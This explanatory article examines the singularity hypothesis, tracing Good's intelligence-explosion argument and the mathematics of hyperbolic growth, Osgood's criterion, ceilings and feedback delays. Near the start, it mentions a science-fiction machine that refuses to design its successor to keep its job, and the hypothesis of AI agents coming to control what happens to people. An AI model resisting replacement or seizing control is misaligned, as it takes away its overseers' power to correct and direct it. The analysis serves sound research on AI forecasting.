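# The singularity hypothesis: its mathematical arguments and its record of predicted dates

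## What the singularity hypothesis says

The singularity hypothesis holds that once AI systems can improve AI systems, their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate and will soon far exceed human intelligence. The idea has had serious defenders among philosophers and computer scientists for more than sixty years, and serious critics for nearly as long.

The most careful statement of the singularity hypothesis comes from one of its critics, the philosopher David Thorstad. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) divides any such hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, a claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that this growth will end in a break in human history. In the best-known version, the quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. It grows because the agents improve themselves, and the break comes when they are orders of magnitude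 (factors of ten) more intelligent than people and control what happens to people.

### Good's argument

The reasoning behind this version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest human. The argument that follows the definition takes up a single sentence, and it helps to spread it out:

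1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is better at designing machines than any human is, and can design a better one than humans could.
4. Humans designed the first machine. So that machine can design a better one than itself.
5. The same goes for the new machine, and for the one after that.

Good left the fourth step implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers stated it in *The Singularity* (2010) and added that the sequence appears only if every machine does what it is capable of doing. Good had already considered one form of this problem, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it would lose its job. He replied that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Repeating the fifth step is now called recursive self-improvement.

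Good used an argument about cost to explain why the sequence should not stall around the human level. A speaker on British television in 1962 had said that a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good answered that anyone who could build that machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. These cost ratios are guesses, and Good gave no data for them.

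Steps 2 to 5 of the argument describe what follows if somebody builds the first machine, but they give no reason to think that anybody will.

The five steps also don't establish Good's conclusion that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. They show only that there would be a series of machines, each better than the last. If the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, the fourth 2.5% better than the third, and so on without end, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Even if each machine were twice as good as its predecessor, there would be no explosion if each took fifty years to build.

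A note to the 1962 essay defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever happened in any science. The essay allows that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though Good thought the odds were against one. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an earlier lecture (Good, 1959), comes closest to giving a reason for expecting speed. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. But this too is a conjecture. The argument depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long each takes to produce (the generation time), but it includes neither quantity. Most of the later mathematics is an attempt to supply them.

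### Three uses of one word

Good used the word "explosion", while "singularity" came from elsewhere. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, adopted the word in 1983 and made it widely known in 1993.

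In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes the singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argues that the cause will be the creation of minds greater than human ones, which could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity.

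Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to illustrate the argument that the singularity would put an end to forecasting. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as intelligent.

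The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the word its third use and its largest audience in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes the book's definition: a "future period" in which technology changes so fast, and has such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. Kurzweil argues that information technology has improved exponentially and at a predictable rate, and he extends this trend into the future to predict the singularity. He treats machine intelligence as one product of the trend among others.

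Good proposed a mechanism, Vinge a limit on what humans can foresee, and Kurzweil a trend. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, genetically improved humans might bring about Vinge's singularity without AI, and chips might keep getting cheaper on Kurzweil's schedule even if AI systems contributed nothing to their design.

Yudkowsky argues that the three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who predicts the state of technology in 2099 by extending the historical curve of computer progress past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both Vinge and Good. The prediction assumes, against Vinge, that the world after that arrival is predictable and, against Good, that the new minds will not speed up progress. Forecasters may be able to use a smooth curve to date the first such machine,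 but if Good was right, the curve will underestimate progress after that.

Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core sense of "singularity", and the singularity hypothesis is a claim in that sense.

### Infinity in a model

Mathematicians used the word "singularity" first. In a model of growth, a singularity, or in full a finite-time singularity, is a date at which the modelled quantity becomes infinite. It is a property of the model's equation. The curve gets steeper as it approaches that date and passes every finite level before reaching it.

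None of the three uses above requires anything to become infinite. In the chapter carried by The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil writes that growth rates will become so steep before the middle of this century that they look vertical, but "will still be finite". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise warns readers to take "singularity" loosely, as the point where our models break down. Chalmers grants that relativity and quantum mechanics, or just a finite supply of energy, would keep any real process from reaching infinity.

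A model can be useful even if it predicts something impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite value to come true. Modellers expect their equation to stop matching reality at some point before the predicted date. Ord compares this with exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process very well even when the whole process is an S-curve that flattens. If intelligence levelled off only after growing a millionfold, a model that ended in infinity might fit most of that growth and explain why it was so fast. Physicists similarly treat singularities as signs of where a theory fails and something it left out must take over. This defence is fair, but the model cannot be used to predict where the levelling off begins, which may be the most important number in practice.

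### Two ways to keep doubling

The difference between fast growth and growth that reaches infinity comes down to how long each doubling takes.

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Something that doubles every two years is twice its starting size after two years, four times after four years, and about a thousand times after twenty. It never becomes infinite, and at slow rates its growth hardly looks like an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

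If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (two years, then one year, then six months, and so on), the times add up to four years. The quantity therefore doubles infinitely many times within four years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the end of the fourth year is its finite-time singularity.

Chalmers shows where such a pattern could come from. Suppose that AI engineers run on the computer chips they design, and that each doubling of chip speed takes two years of work at their original speed. After the first doubling, the engineers think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. It differs from Good's explosion because the engineers get faster without getting more intelligent, although both could happen together. The example assumes that every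 part of the work speeds up, including building factories and waiting for tests.

Growth can also be super-exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. This happens if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes half that time, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, and the growth eventually outpaces every exponential. But the total time they take increases without limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Ord argues that researchers have neglected this kind of growth.

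| How long the doublings take | Time to grow about 1,000-fold | Time to grow about 1,000,000-fold | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always two years | 20 years | 40 years | Never |
| Two years, then a half, a third, a quarter of that | 5.9 years | 7.2 years | Never |
| Two years, then half the previous time, every time | A day and a half short of 4 years | Two minutes short of 4 years | At 4 years |

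The last row also shows why nobody expects growth to follow a hyperbola all the way to the singularity. The twentieth doubling takes about two minutes, and the thirtieth would take about a tenth of a second.

Everyday talk of "accelerating" growth doesn't distinguish these cases. Exponential growth accelerates in the amount added each year, since going from 2 to 4 adds more than going from 1 to 2, but its percentage rate stays the same because both steps are a doubling. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but also of each new intelligence appearing on a shorter time scale than the last. If each improvement is proportionally about as large as the last, that growth is faster than exponential.

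### The strong version and the weak one

On the strong version of the hypothesis, the acceleration must last through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis requires this because of the level of intelligence its defenders expect machines to reach. Chalmers, for example, has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Evidence that AI is improving at an accelerating rate today would not show that the acceleration will last that long. Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down, as world population did in the twentieth century, so a defender of the strong version has to give some reason why intelligence would not do the same.

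The weak version requires only a period of very rapid progress, of any length. Much of the recent work concerns something like this version. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, driven by AI, that packs years of advances into months or less. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace for a year and then stalled, a decade of progress would have happened in twelve months. That would satisfy the weak version but fall far short of the strong one. An objection can therefore refute the strong version without refuting the weak one, and philosophers who defend the hypothesis have begun to make use of this.

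Writers use the terms "weak singularity" and "strong singularity" differently. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) defines a weak singularity only as machines exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. The paper uses infinity because people cannot agree on which level of intelligence would count as a singularity, and a quantity that goes to infinity passes every level. This definition is convenient for modelling, but hardly anyone expects a strong singularity in this sense.

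### Whether it would work, and when it would start

The hypothesis raises two questions that require different evidence. The first is whether AI systems that can do the research would speed up progress, and if so, by how much and for how long. The second is when such systems will exist.

Good's 1965 paper separates the argument for an intelligence explosion from the forecast of when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. The argument appears near the beginning. The forecast, that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, comes at the end, in a list that Good introduced as mainly personal opinion. The century ended without the machine, so the forecast was wrong, but this does not affect the argument, which was about what the machine would do once it existed. A forecast could also be right and the argument wrong, if AI matched human researchers in the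 predicted year but progress then continued at its old pace.

The starting point has become less sharp since Good wrote. He imagined one machine that was better than people at everything. The loop that Chan and colleagues describe only needs AI systems that are good at AI research, and people can hand that research over gradually. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

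Some forecasts derive their date from the mathematical argument itself. A modeller writes an equation for the feedback, fits it to past data, and solves it for the year in which the quantity becomes infinite. If growth is nowhere near the curve when that year comes, both the equation and the date are wrong.

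## How self-reinforcing growth can reach infinity at a finite date

Most of these forecasts rest on one short equation. Let A stand for whatever the feedback improves, such as the capability of AI systems or the efficiency of their software. Then

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows at a given moment. On the right, k scales that speed, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly the speed depends on A. If p = 0, A has no effect on its own growth. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if p = 2, doubling A quadruples it.

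*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* gives a simple reason why p might be 2. It assumes that AI improves at a speed proportional to its present level, A, multiplied by the intelligence of the engineer. While the engineers are human, their intelligence stays constant and p is 1. Once AI systems take over the engineering, the engineer's intelligence is also A, so the speed is proportional to A² and p is 2. Economists instead derive p from estimates of how research output responds to effort.

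### Solving the equation

To solve the equation, collect everything that involves A on one side and add up the changes from the starting level A₀. For p = 1 this gives exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt). For every other p it gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

If p is below 1, the right side rises steadily forever, and A grows like a power of time. With p = 1/2, it eventually grows like the square of time. A eventually passes every level, but World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes growth in this case as decaying toward zero, which is true of the percentage rate.

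If p is above 1, the term (1−p)kt is negative, so the right side shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. The left side is now 1 divided by a positive power of A, and it can reach zero only if A is infinite. The blow-up date is therefore

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

Before that date, A is proportional to 1/(t* − t) raised to the power 1/(p−1), which is hyperbolic growth.

If A starts at 1, its initial growth rate is k and the formula becomes t* = 1/(k(p−1)). In the table below, A has this starting value and an initial growth rate of 10% a year, so k = 0.1.

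| p | First doubling | 1,000-fold growth | 1,000,000-fold growth | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 612 years | 19,980 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 69 years | 138 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 50 years | 75 years | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 19.4 years | 19.98 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9.99 years | Five minutes short of 10 years | 10 years |

For p = 2, the doublings come after 5 years, 7.5 years, 8.75 years, 9.375 years and so on, each taking half as long as the last. Chalmers's example of engineers who run on the chips they design follows this pattern. For p = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and for p = 1.1 it takes 93% as long. Any fixed percentage below 100 makes the times add up to a finite total.

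Halving k slows the whole process down and doubles t*, but growth still reaches infinity at a finite date. Lowering the exponent p towards 1 also postpones that date. The roboticist Hans Moravec found in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that the singularity still exists for any exponent even slightly greater than 1, "just far away".

### The condition for any feedback law

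Economists often model feedback as a power of A because this is convenient and covers both slow and fast growth with one adjustable number, but there is no particular reason real feedback should follow that form. A more general model is dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function.

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from A₀ to infinity gives

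t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral converges, its value is the date at which A becomes infinite. If it diverges, A stays finite forever. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, and it gives the same t* as before.

Mathematicians call this Osgood's criterion. León, Peralta and Villa-Morales (2014), in *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation*, trace it to a result W. F. Osgood published in 1898. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states it with a technical assumption, that f has no jumps or infinitely steep stretches, and a second assumption, that f is positive at every level from A₀ upwards. If f falls to zero at some level, A never gets past that level, however fast f grows beyond it.

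The criterion assumes that growth depends only on A, but people also add computers and money from outside. León and colleagues extend it to growth that also depends on the date, provided that growth never slows as either the date or A increases. A can then reach infinity at a finite date only if the integral converges when the date is held fixed at some value. So if p is 1, even a supply of computers that doubles every year cannot produce a singularity, because at any fixed date the extra computers only make k larger, and the integral still diverges.

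### Acceleration without a singularity

The criterion makes it possible to find growth that accelerates for ever and never becomes infinite. The standard example is f(A) = kA log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The percentage growth rate is k log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A). That also grows without limit, though extraordinarily slowly, so the integral diverges. The solution is a double exponential:

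A = A₀^(e^(kt))

Growth proportional to A log A needs a starting level above 1, because log 1 is zero and nothing would grow. Moravec's version, A(1 + log A), can start at 1. With k = 0.1 and that starting level, as in the table, A doubles in 5.3 years, grows a thousandfold in 20.7 years and a millionfold in 27.

Those times are much shorter than the ones for p = 1.1, which has a singularity. Moravec's version grows faster than the p = 1.1 law at every level up to about five quadrillion times the starting point. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to which process would be faster over any range that people might care about.

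Ord describes how A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers. Each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another's work, so their total contribution is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* has the same formula, with the logarithm as a network effect. He prefers it to a power law partly because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy. But those limits would stop a double exponential too. The example above passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after 52 years. Historical data are a more relevant kind of evidence, and Kurzweil's other reason is that past trends look doubly exponential.

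In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek give the two cases different names. In a "Type I growth explosion", the growth rate rises without bound over time, as it does with A log A. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

No single function marks the border between them. The integral still diverges for A log A log(log A), and it continues to diverge however many further nested logarithms are multiplied in. But it converges if the last factor in any of these products is raised to a power even slightly above 1. Ord regards this border zone as narrow if feedback is continuous, and thinks that small inefficiencies in research could easily push growth out of it.

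Some singularities involve hardly any growth until the last moment. If f(A) is proportional to e^A, and A again starts at 1 and is initially growing at 10% a year, it reaches infinity after 10 years. After nine years A is only 3.3, and it reaches 20 less than two seconds before the singularity.

### Theorems about limited resources

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) apply Osgood's criterion to AI in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. They aim for conditions that data-centre operators could check against their own records of power, bandwidth and test scores.

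The paper's first theorem states that capability A becomes infinite in finite time if, above some threshold, it always grows at least as fast as kA^p, with a fixed k above 0 and a fixed p above 1. If A starts above the threshold, this happens no later than t*, the blow-up time of the power law. The proof uses the fact that a quantity that always grows at least as fast as one that reaches infinity must reach infinity too. The theorem needs correcting for systems that start below the threshold. Its assumptions don't guarantee that such a system ever reaches the threshold, and the printed formula for its latest blow-up time gives a negative number. The correct limit is the time taken to reach the threshold plus the blow-up time from there.

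The second theorem instead assumes that capability never grows faster than a(t) × φ(A), where a(t) stands for outside resources and φ(A) for the effect of capability on its own growth. If a(t) stays bounded over every finite period and the integral of 1/φ diverges, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date.

The third theorem replaces a(t) with physical limits. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a data centre's power supply limits how many bits it can erase per second. Memory and network bandwidth also limit processing, and the tightest limit applies. There is no singularity if the total processing these limits allow is finite over every finite period and the integral of 1/φ again diverges.

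That last condition matters most. Jafari and colleagues promise to show when physical limits "alone guarantee no runaway", but a cap on resources is not enough. If a more capable system gets more improvement out of the same processing, so that φ(A) is A², then fixed resources only hold k constant. In the last row of the table, k never rises, and A still reaches infinity after 10 years. Reducing the power supply would only postpone that date. Preventing the runaway also requires a limit on how much faster a more capable system can improve with the same resources.

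One of the paper's worked cases misapplies the second theorem, which requires a(t) to be bounded. The case supposes that capital grows hyperbolically, so the money for computers becomes infinite at a finite date. Jafari and colleagues conclude that capability still stays finite if p is 1 or less. But a(t) is unbounded in this case, and by the paper's own calculation its total up to that date is infinite, so capability becomes infinite along with capital. This singularity results from economic growth and does not require strong feedback within AI. A more detailed model elsewhere in the paper, with borrowing limits and rising costs, would rule the case out because it allows capital to grow no faster than exponentially.

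### What measurements can and cannot show

Whether the integral converges depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but nobody can measure it beyond a finite range. As Ord points out, faster growth at higher levels can always make up for weak growth over a finite range. Strong growth at low levels also doesn't guarantee strong growth at higher ones.

Researchers usually measure the feedback by estimating a local exponent, the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when A rises by 1%. For a power law it equals p everywhere. For Moravec's A(1 + log A) it is 2 at the start, 1.3 after tenfold growth and 1.07 after millionfold growth. Someone who measured it at the start and assumed a power law would predict that A becomes infinite after 10 years, but A would actually be 5.6 by then. A never reaches infinity at a finite date in this model, even though the local exponent always stays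 above 1.

One of Jafari and colleagues' results deals with this by requiring the exponent to exceed 1 by some fixed margin at all higher levels. This requirement is mathematically sound, but no finite set of data can confirm that it is met.

The 2020 model in which AI systems replace human engineers shows the opposite mistake. Until the replacement, growth is exactly exponential, so even the best data would give an exponent of 1. Afterwards the exponent is 2. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model* acknowledges that the earlier trend cannot reveal what comes next, though it suggests that a gradual handover might produce early signs.

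In the table, the first doubling takes only 12 weeks less for p = 1.1 than for p = 1, although the process with p = 1.1 reaches infinity in a century and the other never does. Noise makes such cases even harder to tell apart. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent measurements needed. Suppose the noise in growth speed is as large as the spread in capability, both on a logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting an exponent above 1 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 25 measurements if the true exponent is 1.5 and about 620 if it is 1.1.

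Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. This seems right for the near future, because if speed has risen more than in proportion to capability over the last few doublings, it's reasonable to expect the next doubling to come sooner. But the date at which growth reaches infinity depends almost entirely on the assumed form of f.

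The exponent also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking a logarithm changes p but not the blow-up date, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

Some changes of scale do remove the infinity. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If this becomes infinite, the system has merely reached 100% reliability on its tasks. Ord thinks the METR time horizon behaves somewhat similarly. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability. The horizon could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

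The scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend also has a maximum. They measure capability by how close a system's error on a set of tests is to the lowest possible error, using the logarithm of the ratio. If errors today are twice the minimum on every test, capability can rise by only 0.69 units (the natural logarithm of 2). A quantity with a maximum cannot meet the conditions of their first theorem indefinitely, so this scale by itself rules out growth to infinity.

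### How a ceiling bends the curve

A power law has no way to stop. Even for p = 0.5, diminishing returns slow A down without ever halting it. To produce a ceiling, the equation needs another term that is negligible at first and cancels the growth later. For p = 2, one simple choice is

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/M)

where M is the ceiling. While A is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost a hyperbola. As A approaches M, the bracket shrinks towards zero and the curve levels off, which gives it the shape of an S.

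If k = 0.1, A again starts at 1 and the ceiling is 1,000, A reaches 100 after 9.95 years, compared with 9.90 without the ceiling. It passes 500 shortly after the tenth year, and about eleven days later it is at 900 and slowing down. The hyperbola's date for infinity is therefore a good estimate of when the upheaval happens, even though nothing becomes infinite. With a ceiling of 10, the estimate is worse and the upheaval is much smaller. A takes 10.2 years to reach 5 and another three to reach 9.

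Early data would reveal almost nothing about how high a distant ceiling is. The first doubling takes less than three days longer with a ceiling of 1,000 times the starting level than with a ceiling of 1,000,000 times, so someone who watched that doubling could not tell which ceiling applied.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some things. Growth might stop well below that level, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. The explosion could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI systems that started it. These ceilings could be many orders of magnitude apart.

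A limit on A's growth rate can also remove the singularity, even if A itself has no ceiling. If A cannot grow by more than a certain percentage a year, however high, then f(A) can rise no faster than in proportion to A. The integral then diverges, and the hyperbola becomes a very steep exponential. Ord thinks the most likely source of such a limit is the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

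## Why delays in the loop can remove the infinity

In the equations so far, every gain in A immediately speeds up further growth. In practice this takes time. A factory has to make a better chip before anyone can run AI researchers on it, and a better training method adds nothing to the research workforce until developers have trained a model with it. Ord argues that this delay determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

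The generation time is the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. The term comes from the study of populations and epidemics. Ord illustrates it with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back, so the volume climbs in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

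### A loop of fixed length

Suppose that every trip round the loop takes three months and adds A² to A. This is the step-by-step version of the p = 2 law, which reaches infinity when the feedback is immediate. Starting from 1, A is 2 after three months, then 6, then 42, then 1,806, and after fifteen months it is more than 3 million. A grows super-exponentially but never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of steps (400 in a century), and each step adds a finite amount.

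Larger steps would not make A infinite on any date. If each trip added e^A, A would soon be a tower of exponentials, but it would still be finite. A also stays finite if the trips get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because the loop cannot complete more trips in a given time than a loop whose trips all take the minimum.

The doubling time can fall towards zero without a singularity. Suppose A squares every year, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, so its average doubling time falls from twelve months to six to three, and it keeps falling. But each trip around the loop still takes a year, so A remains finite at any given time. The doubling time depends on both the length of a trip and the size of the gain, and infinitely many trips can fit into a finite period only if the trips get shorter.

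### The two conditions

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the finite gains from each trip. Then A has a finite-time singularity if and only if

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

If the trip times have no finite total, the loop completes only finitely many trips before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling however many trips the loop completes. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, the loop completes infinitely many trips within that total time, and A passes every finite level before that time is up.

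Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other, as one of Ord's examples shows. In it, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth trip, a little over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the trip times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total, so A never reaches infinity.

In the other example, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 years, but the gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite at the end of that period. Growth is slow until then. A starts at 1, reaches about 3 after four trips, and is only a little over 500 with seven months left. Over any practical period, the process without a singularity grows far faster.

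Whether the generation times have a finite total depends on the same nested logarithms as the integral condition for continuous growth. Times of 1/(n log n) shrink slightly too slowly for their total to be finite, but times of 1/(n (log n)²) shrink fast enough.

### Computers that design faster computers

In the speed explosion, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. It satisfies both conditions and reaches infinity after four years. Ord uses it as a simplified form of Solomonoff's original model.

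Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on AI computers. The constant a is set so that humans alone would double x every four years. Spending on AI computers adds machine researchers to the community, and their work makes the next machines cheaper.

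If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff found that c then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid somewhere near that point, but he thought it very likely that the scientific community would expand a hundredfold within the 11 years.

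In this model, steady research effort makes computing power grow exponentially, as it had in the past. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) called his own similar assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He weakened it to see when the singularity would disappear. If computers produce all new knowledge and their speed is proportional to the knowledge accumulated so far, growth is only exponential. The singularity returns if their total power rises with the square of knowledge, which could happen if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

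The same contrast appears in generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, and their sum is infinite. If it is n² times as fast, they are two years, six months, under three months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* examined the border between these cases in more detail. A singularity therefore doesn't require Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to hold in full.

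### A minimum production time

All of these models assume that when the researchers think twice as fast, each cycle of the loop takes half as long, and that the cycle time can keep shrinking until it reaches zero. This premise fails if making a chip or completing a training run takes a minimum amount of time.

If each generation in the two-year, one-year, six-month sequence also needs three months of manufacturing, the doublings arrive after 2.25, 3.5, 4.25 and 4.75 years. Growth of about a thousandfold takes 6.5 years instead of 4, and growth of about a millionfold takes 9. By then the design work takes almost no time, and speed doubles every three months, which is sixteenfold a year. The designers still get faster without limit, but their speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, so there is no singularity.

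The need to train each new AI system from scratch might set such a minimum. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, disputes that this would stop progress from accelerating. It points out that when training becomes twice as efficient, developers can train an equally good system in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. The paper's rough central estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast, or about six times if developers use one extra doubling to shorten training runs.

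That extra doubling lengthens the total time by only about a fifth. With five, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and the times add up to 7.7 times the length of the first. With six, each takes 89% as long, and the total is 9.2 times the first. Forethought gets a bigger effect from a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives while a training run still takes 100 days. In that model, software goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if no retraining is needed.

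Both calculations let the training time shrink along with everything else, so they show that retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it. They do not answer Ord's objection that training time will eventually stop shrinking. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, but find it unclear how far this could go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on self-improving AI, adds that checking each new system may take more resources. If checks take longer as systems become more capable, generation times could lengthen.

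### Delay without steps

AI companies don't stand still between one generation and the next, so a staircase may look like the wrong model. But a fixed delay has the same effect when progress is continuous. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study AI systems that do all the research on their own software but start work only after a deployment delay D:

dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

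The last factor is the research workforce's contribution, which depends on how good the software was D months ago. The exponent λ measures how research output rises with labour, and β, which is positive, measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. With no delay, A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r = λ/β is above 1.

Li and colleagues prove that any fixed delay D, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. During the first D months, the workforce depends only on software that existed before the start. Its output is finite, so A is finite when those months end. The software from those months determines the workforce for the next D months, so A stays finite then too, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

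In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every D months. Li and colleagues use r = 1.386 as an illustration, taken from central estimates by Chan and colleagues. With a three-month delay, log A then doubles about every 6.4 months. Each doubling of log A squares A, so a 100-fold gain over the starting level becomes 10,000-fold after about 6.4 months and 100-million-fold after about another 6.4. These long-run rates take time to appear. If A starts at a growth rate that would double it every 4.5 months, the version without a delay reaches infinity after 16.7 months, while the delayed version has grown only about tenfold by then.

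The result depends on every part of the feedback being delayed. Appleby and Patterson (2017), in *Blow-up and superexponential growth in superlinear Volterra equations*, analyse feedback with delays spread over a range. If some of the feedback has a delay arbitrarily close to zero, a power law with an exponent above 1 still produces a singularity, however small the weight on that part and however long the average delay.

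Ord accepts that some loops in AI research are very quick. Developing a new chip-printing technology can take decades and finding a better way to train a model takes months, but an AI system can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. He expects the gains from rewriting a scaffold to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement about AI engineering and does not follow from the theorem. If a fast loop could keep improving AI research without waiting for the slow ones, their delays would not rule out a singularity.

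### Growth after the loop stops shortening

Ord sketches the course an explosion might take if each trip multiplies A by the same factor and generation time has a floor. While people do all the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over the work, generation time falls towards a machine timescale and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually A approaches a ceiling and levels off, making the curve S-shaped.

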